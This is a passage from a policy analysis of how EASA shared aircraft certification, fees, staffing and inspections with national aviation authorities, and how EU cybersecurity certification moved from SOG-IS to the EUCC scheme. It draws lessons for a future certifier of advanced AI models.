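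Lawyers disagree about how to classify this arrangement. Ratajczyk compares it to ordinary representation, in which one party acts and the legal effects fall on another. He concludes that if the states lent EASA the power to issue airworthiness directives, no EU institution delegated it, so the Meroni limits do not apply. Hofmann and Morini, EU administration scholars he cites, find direct delegation from states to an EU agency hard to reconcile with EU law, because an EU body following EU procedures would be exercising national powers. Ott, Vos and Coman-Kund call the construction "quite peculiar".

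The doubters have a point. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) stated that the Community had held exclusive competence over the airworthiness of aircraft products since September 2002. It is hard to see how states could lend a power they no longer held inside the EU. The loan better describes relations with the rest of the world, where each state still bears the duties. Ratajczyk also makes a safer argument for the directives, that they are executive acts, which the 2014 judgment allows agencies to adopt.

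In 2013 Turkey's aviation authority argued in a certification case that it had passed its State of Design duties to EASA through a working arrangement, a technical agreement between the two bodies. EASA had to explain that only an international agreement could transfer those duties.

### How much sovereignty did states give up?

"States surrendered sovereignty over aviation safety" is too broad a claim. The answer differs from one power to the next.

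| Power | Who uses it under the EU system | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting airworthiness rules | EU institutions, using EASA's drafts | Moved to the EU |
| Issuing type certificates | EASA | Moved to the EU |
| Performing State of Design duties towards other countries | EASA | EASA acts, but states remain responsible |
| Certifying individual aircraft, airlines and pilots | National authorities | States kept the decision but must apply EU rules |
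| Approving factories inside the EU | National authorities, unless a state asks EASA to do it | States kept it and may hand it over |
| Taking urgent safety measures and granting exemptions | National authorities | States kept it, subject to EU review |
| Overseeing military, customs and police aircraft | National governments | Stayed outside the system |

States gave up control over the approval of aircraft designs. A state must accept a type certificate even if its own engineers would have refused it, and it can no longer add the national variants that the JAA allowed. It can still act on an urgent safety problem, but the Commission can review its action.

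States kept far more of the daily work. The Commission's memorandum described a "fair balance" between central and national functions, with national administrations keeping tasks such as certifying individual aircraft and licensing pilots. Some in the industry had hoped for more centralisation. George reported that airlines and manufacturers wanted to turn the national authorities into regional offices of the new body.

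National authorities still issue pilots' licences, but EU law now sets the requirements. For a government that wants to decide its own standards, this may be a greater loss than giving up type certification, since far more people hold licences than design aircraft.

Governments still have a collective say. Their ministers vote on the basic law in the Council, and their officials sit on the committee that oversees the Commission's technical rules. Each state also has one seat on EASA's management board, as does the Commission. The board appoints the executive director and adopts the work programme, but it does not vote on certificates, so a government cannot use its seat to block an aircraft's certification.

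A state has to leave the system to take its powers back. The UK did so after Brexit, and since January 2021 its Civil Aviation Authority has carried out the State of Design duties for British products.

The EU later extended the system without another constitutional dispute. In 2008 it brought flight operations, pilots and foreign airlines under common rules and gave EASA the task of authorising the foreign airlines. In 2009 it added airports and air traffic management. However, AIN (2006) reported that the UK was leading a campaign to delay the first extension, with private support from several other states. Sir Roy McNulty, who chaired the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and sat on EASA's board, based his case on the agency's readiness rather than on sovereignty. He said that it was not yet equipped for the work, and wanted it to solve its management and budget problems first.

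## Where did the aviation agency find its experts and its money?

Sir Roy McNulty had good reason to say that EASA was not yet equipped for more work. The agency took over design approval on 28 September 2003 and had 18 staff at the end of that year. It relied on engineers from the national authorities that had just lost this responsibility, and it paid those authorities nothing for more than a year.

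### A four-month letter

In its first activity report, EASA (2004) described itself as "not being staffed with technical experts". It wanted contracts with the national authorities, but these took time to negotiate, partly because both sides had to agree who would be liable for mistakes. In the meantime, with the management board's approval, the executive director, Patrick Goudou, wrote to every national authority and to the JAA's central office, asking them to do the technical preparation for the next four months. He kept the final decision on every certificate.

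Manufacturers noticed little change, since they still dealt with the same national engineers. EASA issued its first type certificate on 11 December 2003 and more than 2,100 approvals by the end of the month. About 1,600 of these covered lesser modifications, or about two dozen every working day. A task force of one person, later three, processed the requests that national authorities sent in. Three people can hardly have re-examined the engineering, so EASA must have been signing largely on trust. The workload was still too heavy, and national authorities made wide use of a legal exception that let them act first and notify the others.

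EASA had a basis for this trust because many of the authorities had already passed the JAA's inspections, and EASA let them keep that standing. A new AI certifier could send the same letter to national AI institutes, but it would have no comparable record to rely on unless the institutes had already spent years checking one another's work.

### Who did the work, who signed and who paid

A more formal system followed in 2005. The board adopted guidelines in May on handing certification work to outside bodies, and in July EASA's *Decision No 2005/01/Q* (2005) set up a procedure for accrediting them. The system worked like this:

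1. EASA audited a national authority separately for each kind of work. In 2005, for example, its teams visited Ireland, Poland, Austria and Germany to check how their authorities handled type certification.
2. An authority that passed could sign a service contract. By the end of 2005 EASA had contracts with all the major ones.
3. A manufacturer applied to EASA, which did the work itself or assigned it to a contracted authority. The executive director made this choice under the board's guidelines. EASA's *Decision N° 2011/056/F* (2011) later allowed him to depart from the detailed criteria where safety required it.
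4. National engineers investigated and reported to EASA, and the executive director took the decision.
5. From June 2005 the manufacturer paid EASA, and the national authority billed EASA for its hours.

In July 2006 Turner reported from the Farnborough air show that Norbert Lohl, EASA's certification director, wanted to keep local services local, so that a British airline could still turn to the British authority. But Lohl said EASA could easily move general support for a project such as the Boeing 787 from the British authority to the Italian one, based mainly on quality but also on cost. National authorities that had once been the regulators were becoming suppliers that could lose work.

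The national authorities were unusual suppliers because they also sat on the board that oversaw the outsourcing. That gave EASA a reason to keep clear records of who got which job and why, but it was slow to do so. In 2012 it chose 14 national authorities and 10 other bodies through procurement procedures, and in 2013 it spent about €22 million on their work. The European Court of Auditors' *Report on the annual accounts of the European Aviation Safety Agency* (2014) found the spending legal but called for better documentation of how EASA allocated the tasks. After a decade of contracting out, EASA replied that from 2014 it would record, for each order, that it had followed its own criteria.

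### Hiring from a small pool

EASA planned for 200 posts in 2005 and had filled 153 of them by the end of the year, according to its *2005 Activity Report* (2006). The European Parliament's *2005 discharge* (2006), a summary of the agency's accounts, gives the same total, made up of 132 occupied posts and 21 others.

In 2005, at least, a lack of money held EASA back more than the labour market did. National authorities and industry had warned the agency that Europe had few aeronautical experts and that employers competed hard for them. EASA had 47 empty posts, but the searches that failed were mostly for administrative and support staff. It had recruited another 39 people, who were due to start in early 2006, and had postponed the starting dates of about 43 recruits because it was short of cash.

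The staff EASA did hire came mostly from national authorities, and it used them on the largest projects first. By the end of 2005 it was managing every major airliner and engine programme from its headquarters in Cologne, including the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787. EASA (2007) planned in its 2008 work programme to concentrate on key projects and leave smaller ones to national authorities or other bodies.

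| Date | People working for EASA | Certification work done outside the agency |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 18 | Nearly all technical investigation |
| Mid-2006 | About 250 | About two-thirds |
| 2008 | About 440 | 37% |
| 2013 | About 750 | About €22 million worth |

The 2008 share comes from EASA's *Annual Report 2008*, and the staff total for that year from the European Parliament's *2008 discharge*. EASA brought work in-house much more slowly than it had planned. In October 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), a non-profit that promotes aviation safety, reported that EASA expected to do more than 90% of its work in-house by 2008, but the actual share was 63%. The original plan had left very little work for national authorities after 2007, but EASA (2007) conceded in a board paper that they would now be needed "for some time to come".

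The change in spending was even smaller. EASA spent about €26 million on subcontracted work in 2006 and €22 million in 2013, while its total budget grew from €66.5 million to €151.2 million. The agency had grown mainly by adding staff and new duties, and national authorities kept much of the work they already had. According to its *Annual Activity Report 2017*, EASA gave its partners more work that year on approving organisations, such as aircraft design companies. EASA now has more than 800 staff and still contracts work out.

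The shortage of people also affected work that EASA could not easily hand over. In 2005 it completed only 7 of its 29 planned rule-writing tasks, and in 2008 it carried out 72% of its planned work on the safety of aircraft already in service. Judging by Stein and colleagues' estimate, a public body testing AI models might have to hire on a similar scale. EASA took about five years to pass 400 staff, even though aviation had settled codes and national authorities full of experienced engineers to hire from.

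### Nobody knew what a certificate cost

EU law required EASA to cover the cost of its certification work with fees from applicants, while taxpayers funded its rule-writing and its inspections of national authorities. Before EASA, the UK had always charged manufacturers for certification, but most other European states had absorbed the cost, so no one had a reliable figure for what the work cost across Europe. Goudou told journalists in July 2006, "We simply did not have enough information to work out the fees properly," according to AIN's *Teething EASA confronts budget woes*.

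EASA forecast €39.6 million in fees for 2005 but collected €8.6 million. The €31 million gap can be split into three parts using the agency's own figures.

- **Late rules, about €16.5 million.** The fee regulation took effect on 1 June, so EASA could charge for only seven months of the year.
- **Low fees and fewer applications, about €7.4 million.** Seven months of the forecast would have been €23.1 million, but EASA invoiced only €15.7 million.
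- **Slow payment, about €7.1 million.** Applicants took more than 60 days on average to pay.

Over half of the shortfall came from the delay in adopting the fee rules, which EASA could not adopt for itself. The late start and the slow payments affected only one year. The low fees were more serious because they would have left a shortfall in every later budget. Certification cost about €45 million in 2005, more than even the original forecast would have covered.

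EASA went through four versions of its budget that year. It cancelled most of its research studies and cut the money set aside for national authorities from €34.1 million to €16.4 million.

EASA's reliance on those authorities added to the problem. Manufacturers paid EASA a flat €99 for each hour of work, whoever did it, but the authorities had 25 different cost structures. Many had to recover their full costs, and some charged more than double EASA's rate. If an authority's engineer cost €200 an hour, either EASA or the authority had to cover the other €101.

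Local authorities paid EASA's rent until the end of 2006 to attract the agency to Cologne, and the German transport ministry contributed €1.4 million in 2005.

### The fight over fees

On 13 December 2005 the board held a crisis meeting about a €13.5 million deficit. Learmount reported three options: raise charges by more than 40%, stop recruiting and do less work, or ask the Commission for much more money. Martin Robinson, who represented private flying on EASA's advisory body, called the finances a "black hole" because the fee system was too complicated for anyone to see where the losses arose. He said raising the hourly rate from €99 to €140 would bring in an extra €15.5 million.

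His figures imply about 380,000 chargeable hours a year. Assuming one specialist can charge for 1,500 hours a year, that is the work of about 250 people. In mid-2006 EASA had 130 certification staff.

Early in 2006 EASA proposed raising the hourly rate by 40% and charging much higher annual fees for keeping a type certificate. The annual fee for aeroplanes over 50 tonnes would quadruple to as much as €480,000, as Turner reported in *Aircraft makers condemn four-fold increase in charges*. Britain's aerospace trade association said the changes could cost a large company €500,000 a year and would defeat the purpose of a single certificate, which was to make certification cheaper. Pete Bunce, who led the US association of light aircraft and business jet makers, feared that the increases might be "only the first step".

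The British association had a fair complaint about the promise, but its members were partly objecting to a bill that taxpayers in other countries used to pay. The annual fee of €480,000 was also small for a successful airliner, at less than €1,000 per aircraft for a type with 500 in service. It was much heavier for a type that had sold only a few dozen.

In April 2006, according to Flight International, the Commission offered a compromise that would substantially increase the EU's contribution, to help cover a forecast shortfall of €15 million, and leave the hourly rate unchanged to protect smaller firms. The fourfold rise for the largest aircraft went ahead that spring. EU money had covered 53% of certification costs in 2005 and was to cover about 35% in 2006, although the law still required industry to pay the full cost.

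Manufacturers lobbied to change that law, and EASA partly agreed with them. Its spokesman Daniel Höltgen argued that safety was in the public interest, and that some work, such as monitoring aircraft already in service, could not fairly be billed to any one client. He also pointed out that most EU agencies only gave advice or did research. Few had taken over powers from national authorities as EASA had, so he thought EASA needed a different kind of funding.

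The EU kept charging applicants but changed the prices. New fee rules took effect in 2007, and EASA has since charged fixed fees for particular tasks, annual fees and an hourly rate for some work. In 2008, the first full year under the new rules, the agency ran a surplus. The European Parliament's *2008 discharge* notes, however, that certification staff had worked a lot of overtime that the accounts did not count as a cost. By 2013 fees paid for 429 of EASA's 648 regular staff, and the EU subsidy had fallen to 23% of the budget.

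In EASA's annual report for 2022, the management board was still concerned about whether the agency had enough resources for all its tasks. According to EASA's 2023 report, the Commission's evaluation stressed the need for stable long-term financing.

EASA received 7,283 applications in 2008, and fees spread over that many applications give a regulator a fairly steady income. A certifier of the most advanced AI models would have only a few paying customers, so its budget could fall sharply if one of them postponed a release. The certifier would also find it harder to refuse a certificate to a company whose fees covered a fifth of its staff's salaries. An AI body would therefore probably need public money for longer than EASA did.

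### Suppliers that were losing their trade

National authorities gave EASA engineers who already knew the aircraft, and continuity for manufacturers in the middle of a project. EASA could not have found either elsewhere in 2003. Work on the A380 continued through the change of regulator. EASA had 18 people, so without the national authorities it would have had to stop certifying.

The arrangement was unstable, however, because EASA was recruiting from the national authorities it relied on as contractors, so every specialist who moved to Cologne weakened a supplier. By the end of 2005, EASA had clear signs from its contract meetings that the authorities might lose staff faster than expected, which would force it to take over their work sooner. Yet it was also delaying its own recruitment to save money.

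The decline also made it harder to vouch for the authorities. Under the JAA, inspectors had checked the authorities' design work every three years. In 2007 EASA's staff proposed checking every two years, because the authorities were less stable than under the JAA.

Airlines worried about paying for both EASA and the national authorities. Mike Ambrose, who headed the association of Europe's regional airlines, asked whether national authorities would shrink as EASA grew, and blamed some of the agency's early problems on authorities "protecting their own self interests". His members paid the bills, so he had a reason to press the point, but an authority that expects to lose its certification work does have little incentive to train new specialists or help the agency taking over.

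In 2008 EASA issued a single production approval for Airbus's factories, replacing four national ones from France, Germany, Spain and the UK. EASA led the later checks, and the four national authorities seconded staff to the team. Secondment lets a central agency direct experts who keep their national jobs, but it requires the national authorities to go on employing enough of them.

Relying heavily on national experts was right at the start. The mistakes were planning for this to end within about four years and fixing an hourly price before anyone knew what those experts cost.

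### Taking the work back

The UK has tested how easily a state can reverse this. In 2020 Grant Shapps, the transport secretary, confirmed that the country would leave EASA on 31 December. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) said it was ready, but much of the British aerospace industry doubted it, according to Aerospace Testing International's *UK Civil Aviation Authority ready to take over from EASA after Brexit* (2020).

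The CAA started from a much stronger position than EASA had in 2003. It had approved aircraft designs until that year and had then done some of the work for EASA under contract. Even so, Osborne reported in *UK Regulator Rebuilds State Of Design Capacity Post-Brexit* that it had to rebuild its ability to act as a State of Design almost two decades after handing over the task.

Aviation Week's *UK Bizav Still Feeling Post-Brexit Pressures Despite Increased CAA Workrate* reported in March 2023 that the CAA's staff had grown 29% in three years, from about 1,200 to 1,550. Leaving EASA explains only part of this growth, and that part is hard to isolate. The CAA also became the spaceflight regulator in 2021, and it was issuing more permits to foreign airlines, mainly because the industry had grown.

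The CAA took on the legal duties overnight, but in July 2026, five and a half years later, it was still advertising for a specialist in airborne electronics to help with "establishing and delivering" them (UK CAA's *Design & Certification Specialist*). Another notice, UK CAA's *Design and Certification Specialist*, describes a team that is "continuing to expand" and wants engineers who know hydrogen propulsion. Some of this hiring is for new technology, which the CAA would have needed to understand even if it had kept its design role. But the word "establishing" suggests that the CAA is still rebuilding its expertise.

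When the UK left EASA, duplicate approvals also came back. Maintenance staff now need EASA's approval to work on EU-registered aircraft and the CAA's to work on British-registered ones, wherever the workshop is. Sir Stephen Hillier, the CAA's chair, said in 2023 that deeper mutual recognition would have to wait for a political agreement between the UK and the EU. In the meantime, officials kept in touch informally, and David Kendrick, a senior CAA official, recalled an EASA counterpart telling him that they might not be allowed to meet but could always have a coffee over the phone.

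## Did binding rules make national authorities act alike?

Under the JAA, recognising pilots' licences across Europe took hundreds of separate national decisions. EU law replaced them with a single duty to accept any certificate that another member state issues under the common rules. Ratajczyk calls this automatic recognition and points out that it does not depend on reciprocity. Germany must accept Greek licences issued under the common rules even if Greece has been slow to accept German ones.

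For pilots, this meant giving up a right under the Chicago Convention, which lets a country refuse to recognise its own nationals' foreign licences for flights over its territory. Ratajczyk concludes that EU states have waived this right towards one another, so a German who qualifies in Portugal can fly over Germany even if German examiners doubt Portuguese standards.

The safety of each country's passengers now depends partly on other countries' aviation authorities. Someone flying out of Warsaw may be in an aircraft that the Irish authority oversees and that was repaired in a workshop approved by the Maltese authority. EASA's inspections are meant to keep those authorities reliable.

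### How an inspection works

National aviation authorities could refuse visits from the JAA, but EU law requires them to accept EASA's standardisation inspections. EASA's *Standardisation* and a summary by ULC, Poland's civil aviation authority, describe the inspection procedure.

1. **Choosing where to look.** EASA gathers data on every authority throughout the year. A software model turns the data into a rating for each state in each field of aviation, which helps EASA decide how often to inspect and how widely.
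2. **Preparation.** This lasts at least ten weeks. If EASA's monitoring raises a specific concern, or the Commission asks for an inspection, the authority may get only two weeks' notice.
3. **The visit.** An EASA team leader brings inspectors from the agency and from other national authorities. They examine the authority itself and normally visit a sample of the airlines, workshops and other firms it oversees.
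4. **The report.** The team has up to ten weeks to write it. It sorts its findings into classes by seriousness, and the class determines how long the authority has to correct the problem.
5. **Correction.** The authority proposes remedies and carries them out, and EASA closes each finding once it is satisfied.
6. **Escalation.** If a serious problem remains, EASA reports it to the Commission and can recommend that other states stop recognising the certificates concerned.

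The visits to firms are probably the most revealing part, because an authority can keep perfect files on a workshop that does poor repairs.

The Commission may ignore EASA's recommendation, and it can also take a state to the EU's court without one. Ratajczyk sees this as a weakness, since governments created an independent agency to keep politics out of technical decisions. But deciding whether to punish a state involves wide discretion, which the Meroni doctrine does not let agencies exercise.

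In 2012 EASA's standardisation department had 48 staff and worked in 46 countries, some of them outside the EU. Member states supplied another 134 inspectors, half of all team members that year. By 2023 EASA was carrying out about 100 inspections in a typical year, with around 40 of its own staff and 100 people on loan from national authorities. Ratajczyk contrasts these inspections with the JAA's visits, which he considers closer to peer review. The two do differ, because EASA now chooses the targets and leads the teams, but most team members still seem to come from the authorities it inspects. They take what they learn back home, which probably improves consistency as much as the inspection reports do. However, authorities have to lend out inspectors who may be scarce there.

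### What the inspectors found

In EASA's annual reports for 2010 to 2013, between 20% and 34% of all findings were significant deficiencies that could raise safety concerns if the authority did not correct them. The main cause seems to have been too few inspectors, or too few with the right qualifications.

Salo (2016), in *EASA Standardisation Annual Report 2015*, counted 99 inspections and 828 findings, about eight per inspection, and put 28% of the findings in class D. Under the 2006 inspection rules, class D meant significant non-compliance that would raise safety concerns unless the authority corrected it promptly. If it still meant that in 2015, the share of serious findings was in the middle of its earlier range, with no sign of improvement.

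These figures show that twelve years after EASA started work, authorities bound by the same text were still failing to apply it in hundreds of cases. They do not show that a quarter of Europe's authorities were unsafe, because one authority can have many findings. EASA also inspects most closely where it expects problems, and better inspection teams find more, so a rising or falling share would be weak evidence of whether the authorities were improving.

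The law could not solve the staffing problem. The European Union's 2018 aviation regulation requires states to give their authorities the "necessary resources and capabilities", but national governments still set the budgets. EASA can record that an authority has too few inspectors and set a deadline for fixing the shortage, but it cannot hire inspectors for the authority.

Under the same law, any company or person subject to the rules can report to EASA that states are applying them differently. If this causes substantial difficulties, EASA and the authorities concerned must try to remove the difference. If they cannot, EASA takes the matter to the Commission.

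### The Bulgarian case

Up to mid-2014, the EU had withheld recognition for safety failings only once, when Bulgaria joined on 1 January 2007. After an EASA inspection in November 2006, the Commission saw a "considerable risk" that Bulgaria would not fully comply with the safety rules. Flight International quoted Jacques Barrot, the transport commissioner, as saying, "As things stand, we are not satisfied that Bulgaria meets the required standard." According to Agence Europe's *Sofia partially excluded from internal air market* (2006), the shortcomings were long-standing. Bulgaria's aircraft would still count as coming from outside the EU after it joined.

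The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 875/2008* (2008), which ended these restrictions, describes how the country got back in. The Bulgarian authority agreed a plan of corrections with EASA, and in September 2007 the Commission asked the agency to check the results. Inspectors spent five days there in late November. By then the authority had:

- cut its aircraft register by nearly half, by removing Soviet-designed aircraft that fell outside the EU rules;
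- limited or revoked approvals that did not comply;
- raised the number of inspectors for aircraft in service from eight to 12, and added three support staff;
- written a handbook with checklists for its inspectors, and trained both new and existing staff.

EASA closed 44 of its 45 earlier findings on airworthiness but raised 12 new ones, mostly about how the authority monitored firms after approving them. The most serious was that it did not assess whether firms' quality systems worked. After the authority submitted its corrections, EASA returned for two days in April 2008 and closed the findings that month. The Commission lifted the restrictions in September, 20 months after they began.

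The inspectors' demands produced quick and substantial changes, and adding four inspectors to an office of eight seems to have made a real difference. But the Commission had unusual leverage. It acted under a safeguard clause in Bulgaria's accession treaty that let it shut out the whole country's aviation, and Bulgaria wanted access it did not yet have.

The Commission's ordinary power to end recognition is much narrower, because it works on one certificate holder at a time. If an authority had examined its pilots badly for years, the Commission could not easily use this power to suspend all the licences that authority had issued.

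Ratajczyk leaves open whether the lack of other suspensions showed a healthy system or one unable to deal firmly with serious failings. The Bulgarian authority's response suggests that most authorities fix the problems found before a penalty is needed. But between a fifth and a third of findings were significant every year, mostly for the same reason, so some problems evidently persisted or came back without any sanction. The founders of an AI certification body would have most leverage over a national authority before it joined, and would lose much of it afterwards unless the founding law let them suspend recognition of everything that authority issued.

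### Permission to differ

The law allows some differences between states. The 2008 aviation law let a state depart from the common rules to act at once against a safety problem, to exempt a firm for a limited time because of urgent operational needs, or to approve another way of reaching the same level of protection. Ratajczyk reports that the Commission found in a 2013 review that more states were using these flexibility clauses, and using them more often, especially the last two. Part of the increase may have come from the EU extending its rules to flight operations and airports, which gave states more rules to depart from.

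The 2018 law kept the clauses but put tighter limits on them. A state that takes an emergency measure must immediately tell the Commission, EASA and the other states. EASA then considers whether an order of its own could solve the problem for everyone and make the national measure unnecessary. If not, it recommends a change to the common rules.

A state can still exempt a firm from the detailed rules in urgent circumstances, but never from the essential requirements in the law itself. It also has to limit any unfair advantage the exemption gives the firm. If an exemption lasts more than eight months in total, EASA has three months to review it and the Commission has another three to decide. Shorter exemptions need only a notification, so a state can exempt a local airline for several months without an automatic review.

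Under the 2008 law a state could approve an alternative method for an individual firm, but since 2018 it has had to ask the Commission to amend the common rule so that every firm can use the method. This stops national variants from accumulating as they did under the JAA, though a firm with a good method may have to wait for the EU to change the rule.

Some aircraft and airfields remain entirely under national law, including many amateur-built and historic aircraft and the smallest airfields. States can also opt certain activities in or out of the common rules. For example, EASA says a state can choose to apply them to its own government aircraft.

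### "Not sustainable"

At the end of 2012, EASA's management board commissioned an independent panel to assess the whole system. In late 2013 the panel reported that European air travel was very safe but that the system was "not sustainable in the medium to long term".

The panel was concerned about capacity. Interviewees and panel members had observed that several states lacked the resources to oversee aviation properly. The panel suspected that Europe had enough inspectors overall but in the wrong places. It also thought that too many bodies had overlapping roles, and that aviation was becoming too complex for every authority to keep up with. In the long run, it wanted one agency to do all certification and oversight.

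These were expert opinions more than measurements. The panel received replies from 65% of the states it consulted, interviewed 14 senior figures after agreeing not to attribute their views without consent, and did not name the struggling authorities. One member, Francesco Banal, had been EASA's director of standardisation. That job gave him first-hand knowledge of the weaknesses, but it may also have inclined him to favour centralisation. Inspection findings from the same years support the panel's view at least on staffing.

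The panel did not expect governments to accept a single agency soon, so it proposed intermediate steps. The EU adopted some of these in 2018 but made most of them voluntary.

| Panel's proposal (2013) | What the 2018 law provides |
|---|---|
| States may hand oversight duties to EASA | States may hand them to EASA or to another state |
| States should have a legal duty to share inspectors and expertise | A voluntary pool of "European aviation inspectors" |
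| Compulsory help for a state that cannot do its job | A joint assistance programme, if the Commission requests one |
| In the long run, one agency for all certification and oversight | Not adopted |

An authority that needs help from the pool asks EASA, which coordinates the other authorities' replies. Borrowed inspectors work under the instructions of the authority that asked for them, and their reports count as evidence in court, as a national inspector's would. The borrowing authority pays, although it can pass the cost on to the firm under inspection. The pool is a sensible way to share expertise, but an authority that cannot afford its own inspectors may also struggle to pay for borrowed ones.

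The assistance programme applies only if EASA's inspections have shown that a national authority is seriously and persistently unable to carry out its duties, the Commission has asked the state to fix the problem, and the state's failure to do so is endangering safety. The state stays responsible for oversight while EASA helps. If the state recognises that the programme is not working, it has to transfer the affected duties or "take other measures". The panel had wanted a mandatory solution, which it said would need political will, but the law does not let EASA take over a failing authority's work without that authority's agreement.

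### Who has handed over duties

Under Article 64 of the 2018 law, a state can ask EASA or another state to take over any or all of its certification, oversight and enforcement tasks. The new authority must have the resources to do the tasks, and it becomes legally responsible for them in place of the state's own authority. The state can take the tasks back at any time. The state keeps its rights and obligations under the Chicago Convention, so it has to tell ICAO who is acting for it.

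Article 65 gives companies a similar choice. An airline with much of its staff and facilities in other member states can ask EASA to oversee it. EASA or the national authority can block the move within 180 days by explaining that it would damage its own ability to work. This protects a small authority from losing the airline that keeps its inspectors employed, but it also lets an authority keep a company that wants to leave. EASA's *FAQ n.136770* lists the kinds of approval that can move under either article, including those of airlines, pilot schools and organisations that manage aircraft maintenance.

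Companies requested the best-known transfers. On 1 August 2020, EASA took over safety oversight of Wizz Air, a Hungarian low-cost airline with bases in several countries. Flight International reported that Hungary kept control of the airline's operating licence and route permits, and that the airline's safety certificate would still name Hungary as the responsible state. Luxaviation, a business aviation group, then transferred oversight of its Portuguese operation to EASA and, according to FlightGlobal, wanted to do the same with its other European businesses. EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025) lists the transfer of two more airline certificates and the first training organisation.

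It is harder to say how many states have handed over duties voluntarily, because the list EASA must keep is open to the Commission and national authorities but generally does not have to be published. Before the 2018 law, four states had let EASA approve Airbus's factories. That case and the airline transfers both involve firms that operate across borders and benefit from having one overseer. Neither shows a struggling authority giving up its own work, and struggling authorities were the problem the panel had wanted to solve. A government has little to gain from handing over duties because its authority is struggling, since it would be admitting failure and would still be responsible to other countries for the result.

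### What the costs and accident rates can show

The EU system was supposed to save money as well as make flying safer. In a PricewaterhouseCoopers study from around 2010, cited by Ratajczyk, more than half of national agencies thought their costs had risen since the EU took over rule-writing. Only a few had less work than under the JAA, mainly large authorities such as Germany's that had been very active in the JAA's negotiations. Agencies also reported more pressure on their budgets after handing certification tasks to EASA, although PricewaterhouseCoopers had expected less.

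These answers are the perceptions of agencies that had just lost some of their powers. A 2007 evaluation had already failed to find significant savings in certification, because nobody had detailed records of what the old system cost. Ratajczyk adds that EASA was building a much larger body of rules than the JAA had, and published an average of 19 proposals a year between 2004 and 2013 for national experts to read and answer. He also notes that the JAA had already achieved much of the saving from common rules. EASA might have compared better if it had replaced 28 separate national systems.

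The safety record looks far better. Between 2003 and 2013, airlines from the states in EASA's system had around two fatal accidents per 10 million scheduled flights, one of the lowest rates in the world. In 2012 they had one fatal accident while carrying 925 million passengers on 10.5 million flights.

The improvement is hard to credit to EASA because most of it came in the first half of the 2000s. EASA opened in late 2003, and until 2008 its remit did not extend to airline operations or pilots' licences. Accident rates were also falling worldwide. Every EU state came under the same rules at the same time, so there is no similar group of countries outside the system to compare them with. The 2013 panel attributed the good record to governments' long commitment to safety, careful manufacturers and demanding passengers, as well as EASA's work, and said that the system's structure was not the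 reason for it.

Fatal accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate effect. At two per 10 million flights and 10 million flights a year, Europe would expect 20 in a decade. If better oversight cut the risk by a fifth, it would expect 16. But even with no improvement, there would be about a 22% chance of 16 or fewer. Aviation at least has an agreed definition of an accident and a count of flights, while an AI certifier would probably start without an equivalent of either.

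An average rate is an even poorer guide to whether authorities act alike. If one authority oversaw 1% of Europe's flights and its airlines were ten times as dangerous as the others, the overall rate would rise by only 9%, or about two accidents in a decade, which nobody could tell from chance. A more direct test would be to give several authorities the same application and compare their decisions. EASA's inspectors do something close to this when they visit firms that an authority has approved and judge them all against the same rules.

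## What happened when cybersecurity certificates moved to EU level?

Government security agencies have tested one another since around 2000. Before an agency's certificates were accepted abroad, experts from other agencies followed it through the evaluation of a real product and judged whether it had done the work properly. The agencies call this a shadow certification. It supported a system of mutual recognition of certificates for products such as the chips in bank cards and passports. EU law replaced the European part of that system in February 2025.

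ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts the certification rules, but national agencies and private firms still issue the product certificates. This differs from EU aviation, where EASA issues type certificates itself.

### Agencies that accepted each other's certificates

A buyer cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it would resist a skilled attacker. Common Criteria, an international standard, gives laboratories a shared method for testing this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which adapted the standard for EU use, describes the process. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which sets out what the product is for, what threats it faces and which security requirements it meets. An independent laboratory tests the product against that document at one of seven assurance levels. The level shows how thorough the evaluation was,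 so a product at level 5 is not necessarily safer than one at level 2.

Manufacturers that write their own targets can make them narrow, and therefore easier to meet. Buyers and governments can limit this with a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for a whole category of product, such as payment terminals. AI developers could narrow their certificates in the same way if they could choose which risks the certifier examined.

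Two arrangements let countries recognize each other's versions of these certificates. European agencies signed the first, SOG-IS, in 1997 and rewrote it in 2010. It is named after the committee behind it, the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security. The wider Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has about 30 member countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

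In both arrangements, some members issued certificates and others only promised to accept them. In Europe the leading issuers were Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), and their Dutch and Spanish counterparts. Austria, Estonia and Finland accepted certificates under SOG-IS without issuing any. Certification capacity was largely concentrated where the industry was. The main chip and smart card makers were in Germany, France and the Netherlands, so laboratories there had steady work and the agencies had experienced engineers to supervise it. For a small country with no chip industry, accepting a German certificate was much cheaper than building a laboratory.

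Agencies accepted higher-level certificates from some partners than from others. Since 2014 CCRA members have generally had to accept certificates only up to level 2, or those based on a protection profile the members developed together. SOG-IS members accepted certificates up to level 4. They accepted higher levels only for smart cards and for "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals, and only from agencies that had qualified for that kind of work. In those two fields the European agencies had agreed in detail on how to attack a product and how to score the result.

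SOG-IS avoided some of the JAA's problems because its members recognised one another only where they had good reason to, and the products mostly came from a handful of countries. But only about half the EU's member states belonged to it, and the others had no duty to accept its certificates. A government could also set up a separate national scheme for something else, such as cloud services, and no other country had to recognise it.

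### What the 2019 law changed

The EU's Cybersecurity Act, adopted in April 2019, lets the EU create certification schemes one at a time, each for a category of products, services or processes. Every member state must accept certificates issued under these schemes. National schemes for the same category lose their effect on a date set in the EU scheme, and governments may not introduce new ones. Existing national certificates remain valid until they expire.

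These duties fall on states. Unlike an aircraft maker, a manufacturer has to apply for a certificate only if another EU or national law requires one, as with the digital tachographs that record truck drivers' hours.

The first scheme used was the EUCC, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme. It took over the SOG-IS documents and procedures, much as EASA had taken over the JAA's codes.

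| | CCRA | SOG-IS | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept certificates | About 30 countries worldwide | 17 European countries | Every EU member state |
| Source of the duty | Agreement between agencies | Agreement between agencies | EU law |
| Depth of recognition | Level 2, or a jointly developed profile | Level 4, and higher in two fields | Any certificate the scheme allows |
| Who issues certificates | Bodies in qualified member countries | Bodies in qualified member countries | Any accredited body, with extra authorisation for the "high" level |

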